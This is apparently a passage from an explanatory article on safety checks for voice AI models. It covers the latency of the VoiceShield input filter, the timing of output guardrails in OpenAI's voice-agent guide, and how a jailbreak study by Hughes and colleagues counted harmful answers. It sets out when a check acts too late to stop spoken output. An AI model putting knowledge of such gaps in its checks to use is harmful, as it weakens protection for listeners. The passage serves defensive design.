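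Delay is a smaller drawback in most cases. VoiceShield added 0.136 seconds per request on a single graphics card. Blocked requests came back faster because the voice model did not have to answer them, while requests that all the models answered took 6.6 seconds instead of 6.3. Delay is a harder problem for a model like GPT‑Live, which listens continuously, so an input check must either classify unfinished sentences or lag behind the conversation.

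Output checks can run ahead of the audio because a model writes faster than it speaks. According to OpenAI's *음성 에이전트 구축*, the Korean edition of its guide to building voice agents, developers' own output guardrails run by default on every 100 characters of the answer, roughly seven seconds of speech. They can usually catch a violation before the listener hears it. Even a late check has some value. Hughes and colleagues ignored answers of 50 words or fewer, about 20 seconds of speech, so a harmful answer would not have counted as a success in their experiments if a check had stopped both its text and audio within that limit.

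Holding back the whole answer until a check finishes is safer, and OpenAI may do this to users it already suspects. It advises developers of text products to show a loading spinner during the wait, but a caller on a voice line hears only silence and may well repeat the question.
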